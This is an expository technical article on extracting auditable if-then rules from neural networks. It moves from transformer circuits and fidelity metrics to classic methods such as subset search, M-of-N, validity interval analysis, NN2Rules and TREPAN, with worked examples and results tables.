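# Extracting auditable condition-action rules from transformer circuits

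## What a rule is, and what it would describe in a transformer

Rule extraction converts a trained neural network into statements of the form "if this condition holds, do that", which a person can read, run and check. A neural network computes its outputs from a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes down the logic that results. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first extraction method to 1988 and review 89 papers, whose methods mostly suit small networks with few layers. Researchers have since begun working on rule extraction for transformers, which underlie current language models, are far larger and contain several different kinds of parts.

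A condition-action rule has the form "if C, then A", where C is a condition one can check on the network's input or internal state, and A is an effect on its output. For a network that sorts yes/no inputs into classes, El Mekkaoui and colleagues give the example "if x₁ and not x₂ and x₅, then class 1". A reader needs only the values of those three inputs to apply this rule.

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a network, and someone extracts the rule "if income is below 20,000 and there is no guarantor, refuse". An auditor can read this rule and object to it without examining the network. The auditor can also run it on next month's applications and look for counterexamples, such as an applicant with a low income and no guarantor who got the loan. If the bank retrains the network, a second extraction might show that the threshold has moved to 25,000, which would be very hard to spot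 by comparing the weights before and after.

Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, gives similar reasons for wanting rules. Rules can identify regions of the input space where a system may decide wrongly, and they let an experienced user foresee failures on cases that the training data covered poorly. They can also be compared with a written specification, which Diederich places "about half-way to software verification", because extraction does not prove that the network behaves as specified. Auditing the rules is a way to audit the network only to the extent that the two agree, and much of the work on rule extraction concerns how to measure that agreement.

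### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, a list of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vector begins as a stored code for the token at that position (its embedding), and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as simply the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update that layer l makes at one position as

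h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention block and f is the output of its feed-forward block, usually known as the MLP. Each block "reads" the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a block has written stays there unless a later block cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream. For the current position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, which sum to one, and copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to read is separable from the choice of what to copy, because different weight matrices govern the two.

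The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A neuron has a reading direction k, a bias b and a writing direction v, and it adds

σ(k·h + b) v

to the stream. The dot product k·h measures how strongly the stream points along k. The function σ is non-linear; a common choice, the ReLU, turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. So a ReLU neuron does nothing until k·h passes a threshold, and from then on it writes the vector v at a strength that grows with the excess.

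After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix that yields one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely. Since the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every component that wrote to the stream. (This ignores layer normalization, a rescaling of the stream that Elhage and colleagues also set aside to simplify the algebra.) The idea of rules in a transformer is plausible because of this additive structure. If a component fires only above a threshold and writes in a fixed direction, the threshold resembles the "if" of a rule and the write resembles the "then".

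Neurons are awkward units of meaning, however, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with features: directions in the model's activations, each of which they treat as one unit of meaning, such as "this is an animal". The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, define it by the decomposition

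x = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ + error

where x is an activation vector, each dⱼ is a feature's direction, and fⱼ(x) is the strength with which that feature is active, never below zero. To compute fⱼ(x), the autoencoder projects x onto another direction that it has learned for the feature and applies a function such as the ReLU. Training pushes the error down and at the same time penalizes the use of many features at once, so that only a few are active on any given input. The error term does not vanish, and rules written in terms of features leave that remainder undescribed.

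A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. Researchers identify circuits by intervening on the model while it runs. In an ablation, they replace a component's activity with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. Rai and colleagues warn that either replacement can put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, so performance may drop because the state is unusual rather than because the component is missing.

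Activation patching uses two runs of a model. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", and the same prompt about Italy with "Rome". A researcher records the activations in both runs, then repeats the Italy run with one component's activation copied from the France run. If the logit of "Paris" rises substantially relative to that of "Rome", the component carried information that helps produce "Paris". Copying the activation from the Italy run into the France run tests whether that component is necessary for producing "Paris".

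An if-then mechanism has two halves, called here the detector and the executor. The detector is the part of a circuit whose activity indicates that a condition holds, and the executor is the part that changes the output when the detector is active. These are descriptive labels rather than standard terms, though "detector" does appear in the literature. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found many neurons in the early layers that act as "token and n-gram detectors" (an n-gram is a short run of tokens). In a single MLP neuron, the detector would be the reading direction with its threshold, and the executor would be the writing direction.

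### A toy unit, written as a rule

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), and the last layer has one unit with reading direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and threshold 1. The unit's activation is 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 1 when that number is positive and zero otherwise. The unit adds twice its activation to the logit of "Paris". The only other candidate token is "Lyon", whose logit is always 6.5. The results for three inputs follow.

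| Input | Stream h | Reading 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ | Activation | Unit adds to "Paris" | Other components add | Logit of "Paris" | Likelier token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 5) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | Paris |
| 2 | (3, 4, 0) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 | Lyon |
| 3 | (1, 0.3, 2) | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Paris |

The unit can naturally be written as the rule "if 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ > 1, then raise the logit of 'Paris'". This rule is true on all three inputs, but it is vague because it doesn't specify how large the rise is. Adding the average rise over the two inputs where the unit fires, 4.4, makes the rule definite but wrong by 3.6 on both, because the on/off condition ignores how strongly the unit fires. The error matters on input 1, where a rise of 4.4 would make the probability of "Paris" 98%, while the unit's actual contribution of 0.8 leaves it at 57%.

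One could restore the strength by writing "raise the logit by twice the amount by which 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ exceeds 1". That is exact, but it only restates the unit's equation in words, so extracting it adds little. A real neuron would need hundreds or thousands of terms instead of two.

The other units that write to "Paris" cause a different problem. Someone who reads the rule as "if 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ > 1, the model answers 'Paris'" will be right about input 1 and wrong about the other two. On input 2 the unit fires ten times as strongly as on input 1, but the model doesn't answer "Paris" because another component pushes that token's logit far down. On input 3 the model answers "Paris" even though the unit doesn't fire. The condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the answer, although the unit does exactly what its rule describes. Ablating the unit changes the answer on input 1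 to "Lyon" and leaves the other two answers unchanged. The action in a condition-action rule therefore has to be an effect on the output, and a claim about the final answer needs either many rules together or some account of what the rest of the network is doing.

Another problem is that an auditor cannot tell by reading a text whether 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ exceeds 1. The auditor needs the condition in words, perhaps "the text is about France", and that translation can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. People usually choose such descriptions by reading the texts on which a feature is most active, which Friedman and colleagues consider subjective and often incomplete. They instead state the condition in tokens, as in the rule that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".

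### Criteria for a set of rules

The standard criteria for rule extraction date from the period of small networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed a taxonomy that later reviewers have kept and extended. It classifies methods by the form of their rules, how much they use the network's internals, whether they require a special network or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the algorithm needs. The most common rules are simple logical conditions. Others include "at least M of these N conditions hold" and linear inequalities over several inputs, like the toy unit's condition.

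The most lasting distinction between extraction methods is how far they look inside the network. Decompositional extraction derives rules from individual units and their weights, then combines them into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical extraction treats the inside as unknown and fits rules to the network's inputs and outputs. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle classed methods with elements of both as "eclectic". Applied to the toy model, a decompositional method would find the threshold and the push toward "Paris" in the weights, but would still have to work out how that push combines with those from the model's other components. A pedagogical method would run many texts through the model, record which ones yield "Paris", and look for a pattern in the texts. It might predict the answers well without revealing that the unit exists.

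For the quality of rules there are four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is how often the rules give the correct answer on new examples.
- **Fidelity** is how often they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong.
- **Consistency** holds when rules extracted after different training sessions classify new examples in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility** is how well a person can understand the rules. In practice researchers count the rules and the conditions in each.

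Consistency gets less attention than the other criteria, but an auditor who compares model versions depends on it. If retraining on the same data produces rules that classify differently, a difference between the rules for last year's model and this year's may mean very little.

Comprehensibility is the criterion with the weakest measure. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, acknowledge that it is "problematic to measure" and count the nodes and symbols in their decision trees as a substitute. An example from Diederich shows that a low count does not guarantee understanding. From a classifier trained to recognize the author of business news articles, Diederich extracted only seven rules, with 17 conditions in total. One of them attributes an article to the target author if its value for the word stem "percent" is above 0.079, its value for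 "product" is at most 0.086 and "interest" does not occur. The rule is easy to apply, but it is much less clear what anyone would learn from it about the author's style or about why the classifier works.

The decompositional approach soon requires too much computation as the number of inputs to a unit grows. The basic method searches the subsets of each unit's inputs for those that would be enough to make it fire, and Diederich notes that this search is exponential in the number of inputs. A unit with 20 inputs has about a million subsets, and a unit with 100 has more than 10³⁰. Heuristics that limit the depth of the search make it feasible, but they may miss rules.

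### Measuring fidelity when the interesting cases are rare

Of the four criteria, fidelity decides whether an audit of the rules has any bearing on the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines it alongside accuracy. Write N(x) for the network's output on input x, R(x) for the output of the rules and y(x) for the correct answer. With x drawn from a test set,

fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

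accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ y(x)]

If the network wrongly approves a loan and the rules approve it too, that application counts in favour of fidelity and against accuracy. An auditor who wants to know what the network does should prefer rules that reproduce its mistakes. Fidelity also depends on the test set, so the same rules can have high fidelity on one set of inputs and low fidelity on another.

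Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose a network outputs yes on 20 of 1,000 inputs, and those 20 are the ones an auditor cares about, such as refused loans or flagged messages. A rule that always outputs no agrees with the network on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98%, but it misses every case that matters. A second rule outputs yes on 18 of the 20 and also on 30 inputs where the network outputs no. It disagrees with the network 32 times, so its fidelity is only 96.8%, even though it finds most of the cases the auditor cares about.

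Another of Diederich's experiments had a similar result. The classifier was a support vector machine, a different kind of trained model that is just as hard to read, and it sorted news articles by emotional tone. Diederich fitted rules to its answers on 120 articles, only 8 of them positive. In cross-validation, which tests rules on articles held back from the fitting, the error was 13.3%, and the rules got practically all of the positive articles wrong. They did worse than a rule that never answers "positive", which would have been wrong on 8 of the 120 articles, or 6.7%.

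The usual remedy is to report precision and recall for the rare answer, which here is "yes". Precision is the share of the rule's "yes" answers that match the network's, and recall is the share of the network's "yes" answers that the rule catches. The rule with 18 hits and 30 false alarms has a recall of 90% and a precision of 37.5%, while "never" has a recall of zero. Friedman and colleagues use both measures to score how well their rules predict that a feature is active in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They need both because a feature could qualify for their test by being active in as few as 100 of 50,000 sequences. They set precision to 1 when a rule makes no positive predictions, so "never" would have perfect precision despite its zero recall.

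Their test set contains, for each feature, the 100 text prefixes with the strongest activation and 100 random prefixes on which the feature is inactive, with half of them reserved for evaluation. This balance keeps the rule "never" from scoring well, but it inflates precision. The rule with 30 false alarms fires on about 3% of the inputs where the network's answer is no. On 100 positives and 100 negatives, it would score about 90 hits and 3 false alarms, a precision of 97%, compared with 37.5% on the original thousand inputs. Choosing the strongest activations as positives also leaves out weak firings like the one on input 1 of the toy model, where the unit barely passed its threshold but still determined the answer. An auditor who wants to know how many false alarms to expect in use has to measure precision on inputs in their natural proportions, including weak firings.

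## Reading rules from the weights of small networks

Decompositional extraction works from a network's weights, so its rules can cover inputs that appear in no test set. It starts with the individual units, which in the networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s were mostly logistic. A logistic unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assume that every unit's output is close to either 0 or 1 after training, and a steeper logistic function encourages this. Each connection then contributes either its whole weight or nothing. The unit fires exactly when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than its threshold, so extraction becomes a search for the combinations of inputs that exceed the threshold.

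### Subset search

Take a unit with five inputs, x₁ to x₅, whose weights are 6.2, 6.0, 5.9, 1.1 and 0.9, and a threshold of 10.9. Subset search looks for sets of inputs that are enough to fire the unit whatever the other inputs do. It starts with single inputs, none of which is enough. Of the ten pairs, three are: x₁ and x₂ (12.2), x₁ and x₃ (12.1), and x₂ and x₃ (11.9). Every larger set that fires the unit contains one of these pairs, so the search discards it as redundant. The result is three rules:

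- if x₁ and x₂, the unit fires
- if x₁ and x₃, the unit fires
- if x₂ and x₃, the unit fires

These are exact. The unit fires on 16 of the 32 possible input combinations, and the rules pick out the same 16.

Negative weights add exceptions to the rules. If the unit had a sixth input with weight −2, then x₁ and x₂ would no longer be enough when x₆ is on, because 12.2 − 2 is only 10.2. The first rule would become "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₆", and further rules would cover the cases where x₄ or x₅ makes up the shortfall.

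The number of rules can grow as badly as the computation the search requires. Suppose a unit fires when at least five of its ten equally weighted inputs are on. Subset search returns a conjunction for each of the 252 ways to choose five inputs, and none of them is redundant. For a unit that fires when at least ten of twenty such inputs are on, it returns 184,756. In 1988 Saito and Nakano applied this kind of search to a medical diagnosis network and allowed at most four conditions per rule. According to Towell and Shavlik, the search still produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

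### The M-of-N algorithm

The three rules for the example unit can be combined into one, "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃". Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules found by subset search could often be combined this way, and designed an algorithm that looks directly for rules of the form "at least m of these n inputs". It works as follows on the same unit.

1. Group similar weights. Each weight starts in a group of its own, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25. If one measures the distance between the nearest members, 6.2, 6.0 and 5.9 end up in one group and 1.1 and 0.9 in another.
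2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, here 6.03 and 1.0.
3. Drop the groups that cannot matter. The two small weights contribute at most 2.0. One large input with both small ones reaches 8.03, which is too little, and two large inputs reach 12.07 without any help. The small group therefore never decides whether the unit fires. The algorithm also silences each group in turn while it runs the training examples, and drops a group if this never switches the unit on or off.
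4. Refit the thresholds by retraining the network with its weights frozen, since the earlier steps may have changed when units fire. The example needs no adjustment.
5. Write the unit as an inequality: it fires if 6.03 times the number of active inputs among x₁, x₂ and x₃ exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the inequality where possible. Here it becomes "if at least 2 of x₁, x₂ and x₃, the unit fires".

With M-of-N rules, "five of ten" is one rule instead of 252. The running time is also much shorter, roughly cubic in the number of connections per unit.

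Some units still need several counting rules after simplification. One of the paper's examples is a unit that fires if 5.1 times the number of active inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. It needs three rules, because it fires when at least two inputs in the first group are active, at least one in the first and two in the second, or all three in the second. If a unit would need more than five rules, the algorithm leaves it as an inequality.

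Averaging can also change what the unit does. Suppose the threshold in the example were 8.1 instead of 10.9. The original unit would then also fire on x₁, x₄ and x₅ alone, whose weights add up to 8.2. After averaging, their sum is only 8.03, so the algorithm drops the small group and the final rule is wrong on one of the 32 input combinations. Refitting the threshold might recover this case, but the rule would then also fire when x₂ or x₃ is combined with x₄ and x₅, where the original unit stays off.

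Alexander and Mozer avoid the grouping step. They define templates, which are regions of weight space that each correspond to a symbolic expression such as "n of m", and look for the template that best matches a unit's weights.

### What the 1993 experiments found

Towell and Shavlik tested their algorithm on two problems from molecular biology. In one, the network had to recognize promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. The 106 examples, half of them promoters, were each 57 nucleotides long. In the other, it had to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and those it cuts out. For this they used 1,000 examples of 60 nucleotides each.

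Their networks were much easier to read than most. They built each one from an existing set of imperfect textbook rules, using a program called KBANN. It gives each rule's conclusion its own unit and puts heavy weights on the connections from the rule's conditions. It then adds low-weight connections elsewhere, so that training can correct the rules. The hidden units therefore had names before training began, and on inspection they usually kept their meanings afterward. Training also applied a gentle decay to all weights, to make the networks easier to interpret. The weights in such networks tend to form loose clusters, which suits the grouping step. The M-of-N algorithm required a network of this kind, and they still planned to find a way to train ordinary networks so that it would work on them too.

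The table gives the fidelity of the extracted rules on the training examples.

| Problem | Method | Agreement with the network | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 31% |

On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks for both problems. On promoters, they were significantly more accurate than the rules from subset search and from three methods that learn rules without a neural network. On splice junctions, two of those three methods also matched the network's accuracy, and the third could not handle the problem. Training a network and extracting rules from it therefore gained little accuracy on splice junctions.

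The last column of the table matters most for an audit. A promoter network gives one of two answers, so when the rules disagree with a wrong answer, they are right. The M-of-N rules corrected about nine in ten of the network's mistakes on its training data, although the number of cases is small because the networks were wrong on only a few per cent of those examples. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes weak connections that had fitted noise in the data. This helps someone who wants a better classifier, but an auditor who reads the rules will miss most of the network's errors.

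Subset search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, even with limits on how many it could return. The M-of-N rule sets were smaller than the 14- and 21-rule textbook sets that the networks started from. One promoter network with about 3,000 connections was reduced to nine rules, but five of the nine are still weighted sums. One adds 3.0 for each of four nucleotides that match a pattern and 1.8 for each of two others, and holds if the total exceeds 10. A reader can work out that this requires all four, or three of the four plus at least one of the two, but the rule doesn't show it directly. The paper describes the rules as "somewhat murky".

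Towell and Shavlik also tested rule extraction on the MONK's problems, artificial tasks where the correct rules are known in advance. In each task, a short formula classifies 432 imaginary figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour. One formula requires exactly two of six properties, which can be written as 15 conjunctions of six conditions each, or as one rule with two counts. Towell and Shavlik started networks from corrupted versions of the formulas, trained them, and checked whether the extracted rules matched the true ones. For this harder formula, the M-of-N algorithm recovered the correct rules whenever the network had learned the task, but with seven of the 15 corruptions the network could not learn even its training data.

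### Proving a rule with validity intervals

Most networks are not initialized from rules, and one concept may involve several hidden units that are each only partly active. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun therefore uses validity interval analysis to prove rules about the network as a whole from its weights, instead of extracting a rule for each unit.

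A validity interval is a range within which a unit's activation has to lie. Suppose the candidate rule is "if every input lies within its given range, the output exceeds θ". To test it, the method assumes that the inputs lie in their ranges but the output is θ or less. It then narrows the intervals one layer at a time using linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. It works forward to calculate which activations the next layer can reach, and backward to exclude activations that could not lead to the permitted values in later layers. If an interval becomes empty, the assumption is impossible, so the rule holds for every input in the ranges.

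The unit from the earlier example illustrates this. Suppose its inputs can now take any value from 0 to 1, and the rule to prove is "if x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.9, the weighted sum exceeds 10.9". A counterexample would have to meet the condition and give a sum of 10.9 or less. But the smallest sum that meets the condition is 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 10.98, so the rule is proved for infinitely many inputs. If 0.9 is replaced with 0.89, the smallest sum is 10.86, so the rule is false and the proof fails.

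In a network with several layers, the method can fail to prove a correct rule. It applies linear programming to each layer of weights separately, and Thrun notes that the resulting intervals are wider than necessary.

One can find candidate rules by starting from a single example, whose class is certain, and gradually widening the ranges for as long as the proof succeeds. Thrun did this with a small network that uses the angles of a robot arm's five joints to predict where its tip will be. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. Under one rule, a position is safe if the second joint is at or below 90.5° and the third is at or below 27.3°. This rule needs only two of its original ten bounds and covers 17.1% of all joint positions.

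Coverage then grew very slowly. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of the positions, 100 rules covered 47.8%, 1,000 covered 61.6% and 10,000 covered 84.4%. Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe were very specific because the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box, so no finite number of rules can cover the space completely. Fidelity is perfect within the covered region, but the uncovered region lies along the boundary, where an operator would most want to know what the network does. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

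### How hard it is to check a rule

In the 1990s these limits were known mostly from experiments. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) called for a consistent theory to unify scattered empirical results. Part of such a theory concerns how hard it is to check a proposed rule.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, considers feedforward networks with ReLU units, rational weights and real inputs. Deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete, which means that a counterexample, once found, is quick to confirm, but no known method can always establish quickly that there is none. The result applies to rules made of ranges for single inputs, rules made of linear inequalities, M-of-N rules, and rules which state that raising certain inputs never lowers an output. Wurm proves the same for corresponding kinds of rules in Boolean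 networks, which have 0/1 inputs, step-function units and weights of −1, 0 or 1.

In the proof for ReLU networks, Wurm takes a logical formula made of many short clauses and builds a network from it. The network's output reaches 1 for some inputs between 0 and 1 if the formula can be true, and stays below 1 for all such inputs if it cannot. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula can never be true. A fast general method for checking rules would also quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

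This result concerns the worst case, so checks could still be quick on many trained networks. It does not cover rules that only have to be right most of the time, or logistic units like Thrun's, for which one would first have to specify how exactly the network computes its activations. For ReLU networks, it implies that if that common belief about logic puzzles is true, a fast checker that never approves a wrong rule must leave some correct rules unproved.

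Shrinking the network before extraction is itself difficult. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even when they have a single input and a single output.

### Deeper networks and exact rule lists

Combining unit rules produces many more rules as a network gets deeper. If a rule for the output has three conditions, each about a different hidden unit, and each of those units has four rules, then rewriting the output rule in terms of the layer below the hidden units gives 4³ = 64 rules. Each further layer multiplies the number again. Towell and Shavlik could stop at the hidden units because those units had names. When hidden units have no names, a rule must be written in terms of the inputs before anyone can apply it.

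DeepRED is an attempt to extend decompositional extraction to deep networks. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes it as a modification of an earlier method, CRED, which uses the training data to learn a decision tree for each unit from the units of the previous layer. DeepRED also adapts two pruning methods to reduce the number of units to describe. It assumes that hidden units are nearly on or off. This became a serious restriction after 2011, when the ReLU began to replace the logistic function, because a ReLU's output has no upper limit.

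*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searches for M-of-N rules that explain single hidden features of an image network, and scores each rule by its error plus a penalty for complexity. With no penalty the search picks the most accurate rule, however long, and with a large enough penalty it picks a trivial one, such as "always true". Complexity here means the length of the rule written out as plain conjunctions, so a "five of ten" rule counts as very complex even though its M-of-N form is short.

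Lal and Mithal made a method for ReLU networks that gives up no fidelity at all. They use the fact that a ReLU unit computes one linear formula where it is active and zero elsewhere. Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units:

n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

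n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The answer is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. Both units equal 1 for a red, big tomato and 0 for a red, small tomato or any yellow one. The algorithm finds these cases without trying every input. For each unit, it keeps a list of conditions, each with the linear formula that applies under it, and it merges the lists layer by layer. For the tomato network, the algorithm produces these rules: "if red and big, ripe; if red and medium, ripe; otherwise not ripe".

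The resulting list is constructed to always give the same answer as the network, so its fidelity is 100%, but it is long. Lal and Mithal trained networks with only nine hidden units, in layers of six and three, on four public datasets, after sorting all numerical inputs into three ranges. They then shortened each list by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example. For comparison, they used a simple version of TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method of fitting a decision tree to a network's answers.

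| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity of short list | Short list, on network's errors | TREPAN, on network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

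The algorithm extracted 12,802 rules from the income network, which has only nine hidden units. The list is this long partly because the algorithm always considers the input features in the same order, which makes lists quick to merge but splits general rules into many narrow ones. All four input spaces are also finite and small. A lookup table with 1,728 rows would have reproduced the Cars network perfectly too, so perfect fidelity is less surprising here than it would be for a network with open-ended inputs.

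The short lists match the network nearly as well as the full ones overall, but they reproduce fewer of its errors. On Nursery, dropping just 38 of 280 rules left a list that reproduced only about half of the network's errors. A rule that applied to no training example matters only for unfamiliar inputs, where networks are more likely to go wrong. The samples are small (the Cars percentages match 7 and 5 errors out of 13), but Towell and Shavlik's rules also missed many of the network's errors. Overall fidelity was above 90% in both cases.

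### Networks designed to be read

One can also design a network whose weights already form a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic in which truth ranges from 0 to 1. The value of "x and y" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The value of "x or y" is x + y, capped at 1, and "not x" is 1 − x. A unit that clips its output to between 0 and 1 can compute these functions exactly.

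A unit meets the condition if each of its weights is 1, −1 or 0, where a 0 removes the input, and its bias has one of two values. Suppose p weights are 1 and n are −1. If the bias is 1 − p, the unit is an "and" of its remaining inputs, with a "not" before each input of weight −1. If the bias is n, the unit is an "or" of the same terms. When every unit meets the condition, the network is equivalent to the formula read from it, so there is no gap in fidelity to measure.

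The difficulty is that training normally produces fractional weights. Leandro compares three ways of pushing them to whole numbers, with ten runs on each of six datasets. Rounding the weights during every forward pass always produced whole numbers in the end, but many units were still neither an "and" nor an "or", so Leandro had to approximate them. Combining a faster optimizer with connections that skip layers succeeded in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another. Only one formula in the experiments was exact throughout. It classifies the third of the MONK's problems as "not (body shape or jacket colour)" and is right on 97.2% of the test examples, while the ten runs that included it averaged 71.4%.

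Accuracy was also low on the first MONK's problem, where the three methods averaged between 56% and 60% and guessing would give 50%. Towell and Shavlik cite a 1991 comparison in which 23 learning systems averaged 88.8% on that problem and nine solved it perfectly. Exact formulas therefore came with a large loss of accuracy, even on tasks with 17 yes/no inputs. Researchers have since made a related trade-off with transformers by training them to be sparse. Leandro's approach also requires control over training, so an auditor can't use it on a network that someone else has already trained.

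## Fitting rules to a network's answers

Pedagogical extraction only requires running the network, so an auditor can use it on a network that someone else trained. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik recast extraction as learning rules from the network's answers instead of a search problem. Learning is unusually convenient here because anyone who has the network can get a label for any input, including invented ones.

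### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's later method, TREPAN, fits a decision tree. Each internal node tests the input, each leaf gives a class, and each path from the top to a leaf can be read as a rule. The tests can take the M-of-N form. To build such a test, the algorithm starts with the single condition that best separates the classes, then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same ("2 of a and b" becomes "2 of a, b and c") or raising it by one ("3 of a, b and c").

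TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. It then always expands the tree at the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. Suppose 40% of inputs arrive at leaf A, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% arrive at leaf B, where it matches 70% of the time. Leaf A scores 0.02 and leaf B scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits leaf B. The score is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf, and therefore the most that further splits there could add to its fidelity. One consequence is that rare cases come last. A leaf that receives one input in 1,000 can never score above 0.001, even if the tree gets all of those inputs wrong.

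Ordinary tree learners have fewer examples to work with at each deeper level. With 300 examples, four even splits leave about 19 in each branch, which is very little evidence for choosing a fifth. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to the current node and running the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before each split. It draws each feature separately at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, so some generated inputs will be combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of employment. The tree may then use some of its few nodes to describe how the network handles these impossible inputs.

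TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once enough queries indicate that the network gives nearly all inputs reaching that leaf the same answer. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 internal nodes. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. The table gives results on examples held back from training.

| Task | Examples | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
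|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also beat ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from the data. The difference in size between TREPAN's and C4.5's trees was most striking for protein-coding DNA, but TREPAN was limited to 15 nodes and C4.5 was not. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes than C4.5's but more conditions in total, slightly or considerably so depending on the task, since one M-of-N test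 can list several conditions. Craven and Shavlik conclude from these counts, without a user study, that the two kinds of tree are equally comprehensible.

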